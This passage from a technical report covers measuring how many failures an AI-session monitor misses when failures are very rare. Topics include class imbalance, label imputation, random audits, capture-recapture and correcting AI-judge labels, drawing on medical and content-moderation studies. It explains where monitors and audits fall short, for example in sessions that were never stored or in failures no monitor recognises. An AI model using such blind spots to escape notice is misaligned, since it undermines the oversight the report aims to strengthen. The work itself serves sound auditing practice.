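The calibration error also becomes a poor guide when failures are very rare. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a model that predicts zero probability for every session has a calibration error of 0.00001. A model that predicts 1 in 10,000 for every session overstates the risk tenfold, yet its error is only 0.00009. Both would look almost perfect compared with the values in the table. An operator would do better to compare the predicted and actual number of failures among the sessions near its review threshold.

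### The case for resampling

The largest independent comparison of resampling methods, which Kovács published in 2019, supports their use. Intharah and colleagues report that it covered 85 oversampling methods, 104 data sets and four learning algorithms. On average, SMOTE beat training on the original data for every algorithm and every measure. The AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. However, Kovács did not test strong tree ensembles, such as boosted trees, or compare resampling with class weights or a tuned threshold.

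Intharah and colleagues ran a benchmark of their own with 106 data sets and six algorithms, which makes 636 pairs. How often SMOTE beat the original data depended on the measure:

| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE won |
|---|---|
| G-mean (combines recall and specificity) | 83.5% |
| F1 (combines recall and precision) | 61.8% |
| AUC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |

G-mean and F1 score a model's decisions at one threshold, while the other two measures score its ranking of the cases. Training on balanced data makes a model flag more cases, which raises recall and lowers specificity. When the model previously flagged very few cases, this increases the G-mean even if the ranking stays the same. In the same benchmark, random forests and boosted trees had a G-mean about 0.04 higher with a tuned threshold and no resampling than with SMOTE.

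Of the 69 studies in the review that propose a new method for imbalanced data, whether a version of SMOTE or another approach, 68 rank their own method first. The exception, by Yadav and Vijay, was also the only study with a protocol registered in advance. Its new method did no better than class weights, duplication or no resampling. About half of all the empirical studies in the review chose settings by looking at results on the evaluation data, which biases those results upwards.

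Some studies also resample before they separate training data from test data. SMOTE can then interpolate between a training case and a test case, so the model trains on near-copies of test cases. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of 300 applications that 37% of SMOTE users make this mistake. They cite Vandewiele and colleagues, who found more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect results fell sharply when the data were split before resampling.

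There are still good reasons to resample. Undersampling reduces the compute needed for training, and accurate probabilities matter less to a team that reviews a fixed number of cases. In Andersen and colleagues' largest data set, with 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care, undersampling increased the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19. This measure depends more on the highest-ranked cases, which are the only ones reviewers see.

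Oversampling might also be more useful for failures much rarer than those in the benchmarks. The SMOTE review describes work by Sakho and colleagues, who found that strong models seldom needed rebalancing on 13 data sets. But when they made the imbalance more extreme, one modified version of SMOTE showed promise.

### Importance weighting in neural networks

The cost weights described earlier, also called importance weights, multiply each example's contribution to the training loss. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that these weights affected neural networks early in training but had less and less effect as training continued. Some common regularization techniques, such as penalizing large parameters, restored part of the effect.

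The mathematics of the loss helps to explain this. Let m be the log-odds that the network gives to the correct answer for a failure. When m is large, a weight w makes the loss approximately

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

So the weight has the same effect as requiring an extra ln w of log-odds, which is about 11.5 for a weight of 100,000. A network that can classify every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by increasing all the log-odds. As they grow, a fixed difference of 11.5 has less effect on the boundary between the classes. But the log-odds grow slowly, so a very large weight can still affect the boundary for a long time.

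A large network can easily memorise 100 failures, so training weights based on the harm of a missed failure may have less effect than intended, and the effect may depend on when training stops. If the probabilities are accurate, a decision threshold based on the same harm achieves the intended effect more predictably.

Later methods delay rebalancing. According to Intharah and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2019) introduced the weighting only late in training. Kang and colleagues (2020) trained the whole network on the original data and then retrained only its final classification step on balanced samples. Both groups reported better results than rebalancing from the start. This suggests that the network can learn useful features from imbalanced data, and that rebalancing mainly changes the decision rule.

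A 2021 comparison by Zhang and colleagues found that some combinations of such techniques reduced accuracy. Training on the original data doesn't guarantee good probabilities either. Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained on imbalanced data were more overconfident than those trained on balanced data, even after a second training stage with rebalancing.

More recent experiments have tested models that are pretrained on millions of artificial tables and can classify the rows of a new table without further training. Intharah and colleagues tested one of them, TabPFN-3.5, on 38 classification tasks, with and without applying SMOTE to the training data. SMOTE typically reduced the model's AUC by 0.017 and the area under its precision-recall curve by 0.032. For an earlier version of the model, McDowell and colleagues (2026) found that moving the threshold worked better than resampling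 on two-class tasks. All of this evidence comes from tables and images, whereas a monitor for AI systems usually has to process long transcripts.

### Why a balanced test set inflates precision

A test set with equal numbers of failures and harmless sessions can make a monitor's precision look far higher than it is in use, because precision depends on the base rate.

Compare the monitor in the worked example, which flags 60% of the stored failures and 0.12% of the stored harmless sessions, with a second monitor that has the same recall but ten times as many false alarms:

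| | First monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on a balanced test set | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| G-mean | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| Precision on the stored sessions | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Harmless sessions flagged in the log | 9,940 | 99,400 |

On the balanced test set, the two look almost equally good. In use, reviewers using the second monitor have to read about 89,000 more harmless sessions to find the same 60 failures. The G-mean also barely shows the difference, because it uses specificity instead of precision. F1 uses precision, so it changes with the proportion of failures in the test set. Intharah and colleagues point out that averaging F1 over data sets with very different imbalances mixes the quality of a method with the difficulty of each data set.

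An operator can correct for a balanced test set by weighting the harmless sessions. If it keeps all 100 failures and a random 100 harmless sessions, each harmless session stands for about 80,000. A single false alarm adds 80,000 to the estimated number of false alarms, so the estimate is imprecise unless the sample includes many more harmless sessions. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.12% to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 310,000 harmless sessions.

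The operator doesn't have to read that many sessions to count false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 80,000, a random sample of 310,000 stored sessions contains about four failures, so treating the whole sample as harmless introduces only a tiny error. This doesn't work for recall, because measuring recall depends entirely on finding failures.

### Imputing hidden test labels

The experiments so far assumed that every test case has a label. When some labels are missing, Dervovic and Cashmore use repeated random draws to estimate the precision and recall that the complete labels would have given. Their method has four steps:

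1. Train a classifier and calibrate its scores on labelled data kept out of the training.
2. Give each unlabelled test case its calibrated probability of being positive.
3. Draw a label for each of these cases at random, using that probability, and calculate precision and recall on the completed test set.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and record the results.

The result is a distribution of values for each measure. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, and 700 of them have labels. The classifier flags 100 of the labelled cases, of which 60 are positive, and misses 20 other positives. Among the 300 unlabelled cases, it flags 40, each with a 60% probability of being positive, and leaves 260 unflagged, each with a 5% probability. An average draw adds 24 detected positives and 13 missed ones, so the recall is 84 out of 117, or 72%. Over many draws, 95% of the recall values fall between about 67%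 and 76%. Dropping the unlabelled cases would give a recall of 60 out of 80, or 75%.

Precision varies from draw to draw only with the number of detected positives, because the number of flagged cases is always 140, whatever the labels turn out to be. Recall also depends on the total number of positives, which varies too.

The paper also calculates worst-case bounds. Recall in the example would be 83% if every missing label agreed with the classifier and 18% if every one disagreed. Dervovic and Cashmore judge such bounds too loose to be useful to practitioners, so they prefer a distribution.

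The researchers tested the method on six public data sets: results of the video game Dota 2, drama films on IMDb, a bank's marketing campaign, diabetes, German credit and American incomes. For each, they trained boosted trees, hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the test labels and compared the estimates with the values from the complete labels. They ran 20 such trials per data set. The baseline method dropped the unlabelled cases.

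When they hid 30% of the labels completely at random (MCAR), the average errors in percentage points were:

| Treatment of unlabelled cases | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Impute with calibrated probabilities | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Impute with the overall share of positives | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Impute with a probability of 50% | 4.5 | 10.3 | 9.2 |

Calibrated imputation helped, although the first two methods' uncertainty intervals for precision overlap. When labels are missing completely at random (MCAR), dropping the unlabelled cases introduces no bias, so the only error imputation can reduce is random error.

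The third row uses the overall share of positives as the probability for every unlabelled case. This probability is right on average, but using it was much worse than dropping the unlabelled cases. Cases the classifier flagged get the same probability as cases it didn't, so the imputed labels are unrelated to the classifier's verdicts and make the classifier look worse than it is.

Dervovic and Cashmore also checked whether their distributions had the right width. If they did, the true value would fall below the 10th percentile in 10% of trials, below the 20th in 20%, and so on. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible, calibrated imputation scored 0.04 for recall and 0.02 for F1, while dropping the unlabelled cases scored 0.09 for both.

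The largest reported gain, for AUC, deserves less confidence. Dropping the unlabelled cases gave an average error of about 0.10, compared with 0.01 for imputation. But the error from dropping cases was just as large when only 10% of the labels were missing. Randomly missing labels should cause smaller errors when fewer are missing, so most of this error probably has another cause.

### When dropping unlabelled cases works better

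In the MNAR experiments, Dervovic and Cashmore set the share of positives among the hidden labels at values from 10% to 90%. All the methods became less accurate. Imputation still usually did better than dropping the unlabelled cases, except on recall, where dropping them did better.

The experiment's design favours the simpler method here. The researchers chose how many positives to hide but apparently picked them at random, so the remaining positives were still a fair sample of all positives. Recall depends only on positives, so it can be estimated from that sample.

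For example, a classifier tested on 1,000 cases might flag 150 of the 200 positives and 50 harmless cases, giving a recall of 75%. If 300 labels are then hidden, only 30 of them positive, the 170 remaining positives include on average 127.5 that the classifier flagged, so dropping the unlabelled cases still gives 75%. Imputation gives about 73%, because its probabilities imply about 46 positives among the hidden cases instead of 30, and too many of the extra ones count as missed.

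Dropping cases with hidden labels can still bias precision. In this example, the 161 flagged cases that still have labels include 127.5 positives, which gives a precision of 79% instead of the true 75%. Imputing the hidden labels gives about 78%. In the experiments, though, when only 10% or 20% of the hidden labels were positive, crude probabilities produced better-shaped distributions for precision than calibrated ones did.

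Deployment logs usually have a different pattern. If reviewers read only what a monitor flags, the monitor caught every labelled failure. In the worked example, dropping the unlabelled sessions would give a recall of 100% (60 out of 60), while the true recall for stored sessions is 60%. Dervovic and Cashmore did not test this pattern, or any other in which the chance of a label depends on the classifier's score. So their result doesn't justify dropping unlabelled sessions when the monitor's flags determine which ones are labelled.

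### How far these data are from one failure in 100,000

The paper doesn't state how common positives were in its six data sets, but Liu used two of them. Positives make up 30% of the German credit data and about 24% of the income data. A failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions is at least 24,000 times rarer than the positives in either data set.

Calibration would degrade first. Dervovic and Cashmore used a calibrator that groups scores into ten bins. If each bin held a tenth of the 8,000,000 stored sessions in the worked example, the riskiest bin would contain all 10,000 flagged sessions and 790,000 others. It would hold about 64 failures, so every session in it would get a failure probability of 1 in 12,500. The true probability for flagged sessions is 0.6%, 75 times higher. An operator could use narrower bins at the risky end, but most of the other bins would contain few failures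 or none.

The paper proves that its method tolerates noise in the individual probabilities as long as each one is right on average. That condition is easier to meet at a rate of 24% than at 1 in 100,000, where overlooking a few failures can change the average by a factor of several.

The paper's bell-curve shortcut is also less reliable for rare events. If every unlabelled case has the same small probability of being positive, the paper's upper limit on the approximation's error for a simple count is about 0.56 divided by the square root of the expected number of hidden positives. The limit is 1 percentage point when 3,000 hidden positives are expected, 9 points for 40, and 56 points for one. An operator can avoid this problem by using the random draws directly, but the draws still depend on the same probabilities.

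Researchers could approximate the real problem more closely by deleting positives from a large data set. The intensive-care data that Andersen and colleagues used contain about 68,000 low readings among 3.7 million. Keeping only 37 of the low readings would create a base rate of about 1 in 100,000, and researchers could then hide the label of every reading that a monitor had not flagged. This would test how well the corrections work with very few positives. But all 37 would still be episodes of low blood sugar, whereas an AI system's 37 known failures might have a dozen different causes, and its undiscovered failures might have others.

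## Audits of live systems by random sampling

To learn how many failures a monitor misses, reviewers have to read sessions that it did not flag. They can estimate the number from a random sample of those sessions. This makes the work more practical when failures are rare and reviewers are expensive, conditions that give an operator good reason to review only flagged sessions.

### Verification bias

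An analyst who treats the 10,000 flagged sessions in the worked example as the whole log will calculate a recall of 100% instead of 60% and a specificity of 0% instead of 99.88%, because the monitor flagged every session that the reviewers read.

Medical researchers call this error verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease. Patients who test positive usually have coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries that settles the diagnosis. Most of those who test negative never have one, so nobody learns which of them were ill. The article cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies of medical tests, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

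Content moderation has the same problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) argues that platforms should report precision and recall. It illustrates why with a crude keyword filter built for 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. A platform can measure such a filter's precision by checking the comments the filter removed, but to measure recall it must also check comments that stayed up.

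### Estimating the misses from a random sample

A random audit makes the missing-at-random assumption true by design, because the random number generator picks sessions independently of whether they failed.

Let Dᵢ be 1 if unflagged session i was a failure and 0 otherwise. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the audit selects the session, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate applies inverse-probability weighting to the number of missed failures, M:

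M̂ = the sum over all unflagged sessions of Iᵢ × Dᵢ / πᵢ

The sessions have already happened, so every Dᵢ is fixed and only the selection is random. Over all possible selections, the average of Iᵢ is πᵢ. Therefore

E[M̂] = the sum of πᵢ × Dᵢ / πᵢ = the sum of Dᵢ = M

The derivation requires that πᵢ, the probability of auditing session i, be known and above zero for every unflagged session, and that the reviewers' verdicts be correct. It does not require a model of failures or their causes. If the audit picks m of N unflagged sessions with equal probability, each failure it finds adds N/m to M̂, the estimated number of unflagged failures. The estimated recall is the number of flagged failures divided by the sum of that number and M̂.

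An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single audit if the sample contains almost no failures. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study to test standard corrections. Varying the number of false negatives from 0 to 4 in a single data set produced corrected AUCs ranging from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852.

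### What an audit shows if it finds nothing

Suppose the operator in the worked example audits a random sample of 10,000 of its 7,990,000 unflagged stored sessions. The unflagged sessions contain 40 failures, so a sample of this size contains 0.05 failures on average. In about 95% of such audits, the operator finds no failures and estimates the monitor's recall at 100%, the same wrong answer as before. In nearly all the others, the operator finds one failure, which scales up to 799 across all the unflagged sessions and gives an estimated recall of 7%.

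An audit that finds no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random sessions contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper 95% limit is therefore about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

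For 10,000 sessions, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 2,400 missed failures among the unflagged sessions, so the monitor's recall on stored sessions could be as low as 60/2,460, or 2.4%.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. Here the limit is 60 times the true number of misses, so an operator should publish it as an upper limit, not as an estimate.

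To lower the limit enough to show that recall is at least 50%, the operator would have to read about 400,000 unflagged sessions without finding a failure, which would take 33,000 hours at five minutes each. The operator would probably not succeed, because a sample of that size would contain two of the 40 misses on average and would have only a 13% chance of containing none.

### Sampling risky sessions more heavily

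The monitor's scores can help direct the audit. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged sessions with the highest risk scores contain 30 of the 40 missed failures. If reviewers read a random half of these sessions, they can expect to find 15 failures, each of which counts as two in the estimate because only half the sessions were read. That is 300 times as many as they would expect to find in 10,000 sessions chosen at random from the whole unflagged group.

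But an audit confined to those 20,000 sessions gives the other 7,970,000 an inclusion probability of zero. The operator would estimate 30 misses instead of 40. The error is small in this example only because the other sessions contain just 10 misses, which the operator doesn't know. It ranked the sessions with the same monitor that overlooked these failures, and that monitor could give a low score to every instance of a new kind of failure.

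The operator therefore has to divide its reviews between the two groups. The table shows some ways to divide 10,000 reviews. The last column applies the rule of three to the lower-risk group, assuming that reviewers find no failures there.

| Reviews of the 20,000 riskiest | Reviews of the others | Expected failures found | Standard deviation of the estimated misses | Upper limit on misses among the others |
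|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9,975 | 0.05 | 179 | 2,400 |
| 800 | 9,200 | 1.2 | 97 | 2,600 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.5 | 127 | 4,800 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 13.5 | 282 | 23,900 |

The first row divides the reviews as a simple random sample would. The second is close to Neyman allocation, the best division for counting, which assigns reviews to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. This row puts 92% of the reviews in the group with a quarter of the misses, because each failure found there represents hundreds of others and adds far more to the error. An operator that wants new examples for training its detector would prefer the last row, but that division makes the count less precise than simple random sampling does. Even the smallest standard deviation in the table is more than twice the number of misses, so 10,000 reviews are too few for a useful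 count however the operator divides them.

Wei and colleagues point out that a poor risk score makes such an audit less efficient but does not bias it, because people still label a random sample from every group. They divided the comments that their filter had left up into groups by a classifier's score. The best designs needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, while the worst saved no labels. These comments were far easier to audit than a deployment log, because 4.1% of them were toxic and catastrophic failures are much rarer.

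Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate that share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. In the worked example, which has 40 misses, a simple random audit would have to cover 71% of the unflagged sessions to be that precise.

### Tests on medical records

Hospitals use algorithms to search electronic records for patients with a particular condition, and clinicians check the results by reading some of the charts. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose reading the chart of every patient the algorithm flags and of a simple random sample of the rest. They estimate the number of cases the algorithm missed with the Horvitz–Thompson formula.

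They first tested the method on simulated groups of 3,000 patients. The 162 scenarios varied how common the disease was (5%, 10% or 20%), how well the algorithm worked, whether its misses clustered among high-risk patients, and how many charts the reviewers read. Each scenario ran 2,000 times. A naive analysis, which treated the reviewed patients as if they were the whole group, overestimated recall by 13 percentage points on average and underestimated specificity by 38. The weighted estimate of recall was about half a point too high, a small bias that arises because recall is a ratio. Average coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 94.1% to 96.1%, depending on the measure, but the intervals for recall were wide, averaging about 23 points.

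The researchers then applied the method to an algorithm that detects when breast cancer has returned. Reviewers had read the charts of all 3,336 patients, so the researchers knew which patients had a recurrence and could repeat the audit 500 times with different random samples. Of the 2,503 patients with enough follow-up to judge the first three years, 108 had a recurrence. The algorithm caught 68 of these and missed 40, a recall of 63%. When each audit sampled 125 unflagged patients, the recall estimates averaged 66%, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 45% to 87%.

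The worked example also has 40 misses, but they are spread over 7,990,000 unflagged sessions instead of 2,367 unflagged patients. A sample of 125 patients contains about two missed recurrences on average. To find as many missed failures on average, the operator would have to read about 420,000 sessions, and its estimate of recall would be roughly as imprecise as the hospital's.

Tang and colleagues also tried an adaptive design, which starts with a pilot sample and uses Neyman allocation for the remaining charts if the pilot suggests a worthwhile gain. In the simulations, this reduced the error by about 4% when the risk score predicted the misses well. It did not consistently help with the breast cancer data, where even a perfect allocation would have reduced the variance only modestly because the misses were not very concentrated. The larger gain in the table above depends on the very favourable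 assumption that 0.25% of the sessions contain 75% of the misses.

The researchers also repeated the 162 simulated scenarios with non-random selection. In the second phase of review, the odds of being selected were 1.2 times as high for simulated patients with the disease as for other patients in the same risk group. This lowered the estimates of recall, and the intervals contained the true value less often. Lower estimates make sense because reviewers found more misses than random selection would have, and still gave each one its full weight.

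In an audit of AI sessions, the opposite error seems at least as likely. If reviewers skip transcripts that are very long or fail to load, and sessions with failures are more often long or corrupted, the audit will find too few misses and overestimate recall. Reviewers should not replace a difficult session with an easier one. An operator can count the unreadable sessions and calculate how much the result would change if some were failures.

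### A daily audit at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a random audit that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run every day for more than a year. The audit estimates the share of all views that go to content violating a given policy, so each image counts in proportion to its views.

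Each item receives a sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from the platform's safety models, and ε is a small positive number that keeps every item eligible. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. If p is an item's share of the total weight, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

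θ̂ = (the sum of C × Y / p) / (the sum of C / p)

with both sums taken over the sampled items. This is a Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, a relative of Horvitz–Thompson for samples that can include the same item twice.

With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel out and C/p is proportional to 1/(s + ε), where s is the item's risk score. Ignoring ε, a violation with a score of 0.01 adds 80 times as much to the estimate as one with a score of 0.8. Sampling by risk makes violations easier to find, but a single violation with a low score can make up most of the day's estimate.

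Pinterest monitors this danger with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the sampled items' weights, C/p, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 items have a weight of 1 and one item has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² / 10,099, or about 4, so the 100 labels are about as informative as four equally weighted ones.

Dobi and colleagues measured the trade-off on simulated data in which violations made up about 0.5% of views. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels. Making the risk scores less accurate widened the intervals by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of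 the true value.

In production, using risk scores increased violations found per label by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy, using an AI model whose errors need separate checks. If failures occurred once in 80,000 sessions, a random sample of 100,000 sessions would contain about 1.3 failures on average, and an elevenfold improvement would raise that to about 14. A daily audit on this scale could be useful even for very rare failures. However, the improvement depends on how well the risk score identifies failures, and Pinterest has many more past violations to train its models on than an operator with 60 known failures.

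Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports across policies. Dobi and colleagues point out that many harms go unreported and that some users don't report content they were looking for. An operator that tracks only complaints could miss a rise in failures, or mistake a change in how often people complain for a change in how often the system fails. The weak correlation does not prove that the audit is more accurate than user reports. Pinterest keeps the absolute levels confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with other evidence.

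### An audit of agent transcripts

Agents' transcripts are longer and harder to judge than images. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to scan transcripts of agents taking standard tests. The scanners looked for flaws in the tests, such as a correct answer left where the agent could find it. The transcripts were not live traffic, but the statistical problem is the same as for failures in a log.

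The researchers wanted about 100 verified flaws to measure a scanner's recall to within roughly 10 percentage points. For each kind of flaw, they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Even with this deliberate search for positives, they struggled to reach their target. The results for the scanner based on GPT-5.4 were:

| Flaw | Verified cases | Share flagged among reviewed cases | Weighted recall (95% interval) |
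|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 62 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |
| Answer easy to guess | 19 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
| Broken tools | 10 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |

The weights make the largest difference for unclear answer formats. The scanner flagged 14 of the 20 verified cases, but reviewers had read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts than of the flagged ones. Each of the six misses therefore represented many unread transcripts, and weighting lowered the estimated recall from 70% to 25%. Reviewers could also see the scanners' verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

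Mohl and colleagues calculate that finding 100 flawed transcripts by random sampling takes about 1,000 reviews if 10% of transcripts have the flaw. If 1 in 80,000 has it, finding 100 would take 8,000,000 reviews, which is every stored session in the worked example.

### Comparing the finds of two monitors

Capture–recapture is meant to estimate the number of missed failures without anyone having to read unflagged sessions. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

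Suppose one monitor finds 60 failures in the stored sessions, a second finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second monitor caught 30 of the first one's 60, or half. If it also caught half of all the failures, there must be 50/0.5 = 100. In general, the estimate is

total = (finds of the first × finds of the second) / shared finds

The two monitors found 80 different failures between them, so by this estimate both missed another 20. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chapman version of the estimate, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result to reduce bias. It gives 99 here, with a standard deviation of about 8.

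*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for the method. The population must be closed, the analyst must be able to match cases between the two sources, the sources must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in each source. A log with session numbers can meet the first two. The other two are doubtful for monitors because some failures are easier to recognise than others, and the same failures will often be easy for both monitors to detect.

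If the log also contains 60 failures of a kind that neither monitor can recognise, the monitors still find 60 and 50 failures, with 30 in common. The estimate is still 100, although the true total is now 160. The estimate is also too low when both monitors tend to find the same failures. If there are 100 failures and the monitors find 60 and 50, with 45 in common, the estimate is 60 × 50 / 45, or about 67.

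Studies of official registers also face this problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that when the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death at work in Norway, the doctor who certifies the death probably also hears about it. A death in one register is then more likely to appear in another, so the estimated total is too low. The article cites earlier work showing that independence cannot be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because a third is needed to assess the dependence between the other two. However, a third monitor trained on the same known failures as the first two would probably miss the same cases, so it would add little.

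A random sample solves the problem, because its selections cannot depend on what a monitor recognises. Doerfler and colleagues call such a sample an "anchor stream". If every stored session has a known probability ψ of being in it, then

total = failures known from either source, with each one that only the sample found counted as 1/ψ

If every session a monitor flagged has been reviewed, this is again the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. It is also more practical than the ordinary capture–recapture formula, which would divide by zero if the sample contained none of the 60 failures the monitor found. A 1% sample of the stored sessions has a 55% chance of missing all 60.

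*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) gives conditions for an anchor stream in disease testing. Researchers should select people for random tests only after voluntary testing has closed, so that neither process affects the other. Almost everyone selected must be available, and the test must be accurate. For a log, users should therefore not be able to delete a selected session before someone reads it, and reviewers should apply the same standard to flagged and unflagged sessions.

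### Sessions that an audit cannot reach

An audit of stored sessions provides no information about failures in the 2,000,000 unstored ones, whose inclusion probability is zero. Even an operator that read every stored session would have no evidence that the monitor's recall over all sessions is half its recall on stored ones.

An audit can account for sessions missing from the log if the logger discards sessions at random. Suppose the logger stores each session with a probability of 20%, and reviewers read a random 1% of the stored sessions. Every session then has a 0.2% chance of being reviewed, so each failure in the sample represents an estimated 500 failures across all sessions, including the discarded ones.

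When a contract forbids the developer from storing sessions, the customer may still have its own records. It could review a random sample of them and report only how many sessions it read and how many failures it found. The developer would have to trust the customer's verdicts, but the customer's sessions would no longer have an inclusion probability of zero.

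## Audits that rely on an AI model to label failures

Reading all 8,000,000 stored sessions in the worked example would take more than 300 years of full-time work at five minutes per session. Many audits therefore use a judge, an AI model that labels sessions in place of a person. Pinterest's judge costs about 95% less per label than human review, according to Dobi and colleagues, and labels more than a million items a day. At that speed a judge could label the whole log in about a week, although long transcripts take more time than images.

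Judges also make mistakes, and when failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures it finds, as happened with the example monitor.

### Why false alarms dominate the measured rate

Let θ be the true failure rate, r the judge's recall and s its specificity. The judge labels two groups of sessions as failures: the real failures it recognises and the harmless sessions it gets wrong. The measured rate p is therefore

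p = r × θ + (1 − s) × (1 − θ)

Suppose the judge has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among the stored sessions, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags about 8,000 of the 7,999,900 harmless sessions. In total it flags about 8,080 sessions, or 0.101%, which is 81 times the true failure rate.

Missed failures can lower this judge's measured rate by at most 20%, but as failures become rarer, false alarms can make it any number of times higher than the true rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. For the judge in the example, misses and false alarms cancel out at a base rate of about 1 in 200, and below that the measured rate is too high. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, and treats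 a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until it has investigated.

Replacing the judge can also change the measured rate, even if nothing else changes. For one Pinterest policy, the recall of the individual models tested ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests in 1978. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

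θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

The numerator removes the expected false alarms, and the denominator makes up for the missed failures. With the right values for the example, the result is 0.00001 / 0.799, or about 1 in 80,000, which gives the correct count of 100 failures. With slightly wrong values, it can be useless:

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Corrected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
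| 80% (correct) | 99.9% (correct) | 100 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 133 |
| 80% | 99.91% | 1,101 |
| 80% | 99.89% | −901 |

An error of 20 percentage points in the AI model's recall changes the estimated failure rate by a third, while an error of only 0.01 percentage points in its false-alarm rate makes the estimate 11 times too high or pushes it below zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same imbalance for a related estimator. If θ is the base rate of failures, a small error in recall matters θ/(1 − θ) times as much as an equal error in the false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 1 in 80,000, the error in the false-alarm rate therefore matters about 80,000 times as much.

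A small error in specificity matters far less to the corrected rate when failures are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 31,132 add-ons for AI agents with a scanner that combines fixed rules with AI models, and flagged 26.1% as vulnerable. On 200 add-ons that people had labelled, the scanner caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated true rate of 26.4%. A one-point error in specificity would change that estimate by about one point.

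### How precisely an operator can know the false-alarm rate

Operators usually estimate specificity from a human-labelled validation set. If the set contains 1,000 harmless sessions, the judge in the example will wrongly flag one of them on average. In 37% of such sets it flags none, so the estimated specificity is 100% and the corrected count is 10,100 failures. In another 37% it flags exactly one, and the corrected count is right. In the other 26% it flags two or more, and the corrected count is negative.

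Even if the operator validated the judge on a million harmless sessions, the estimated number of failures would have a standard deviation of about 340 when the true count is 100. If the operator knew the judge's long-run specificity exactly, the standard deviation would still be about 112, because the number of false alarms in any one log varies by chance.

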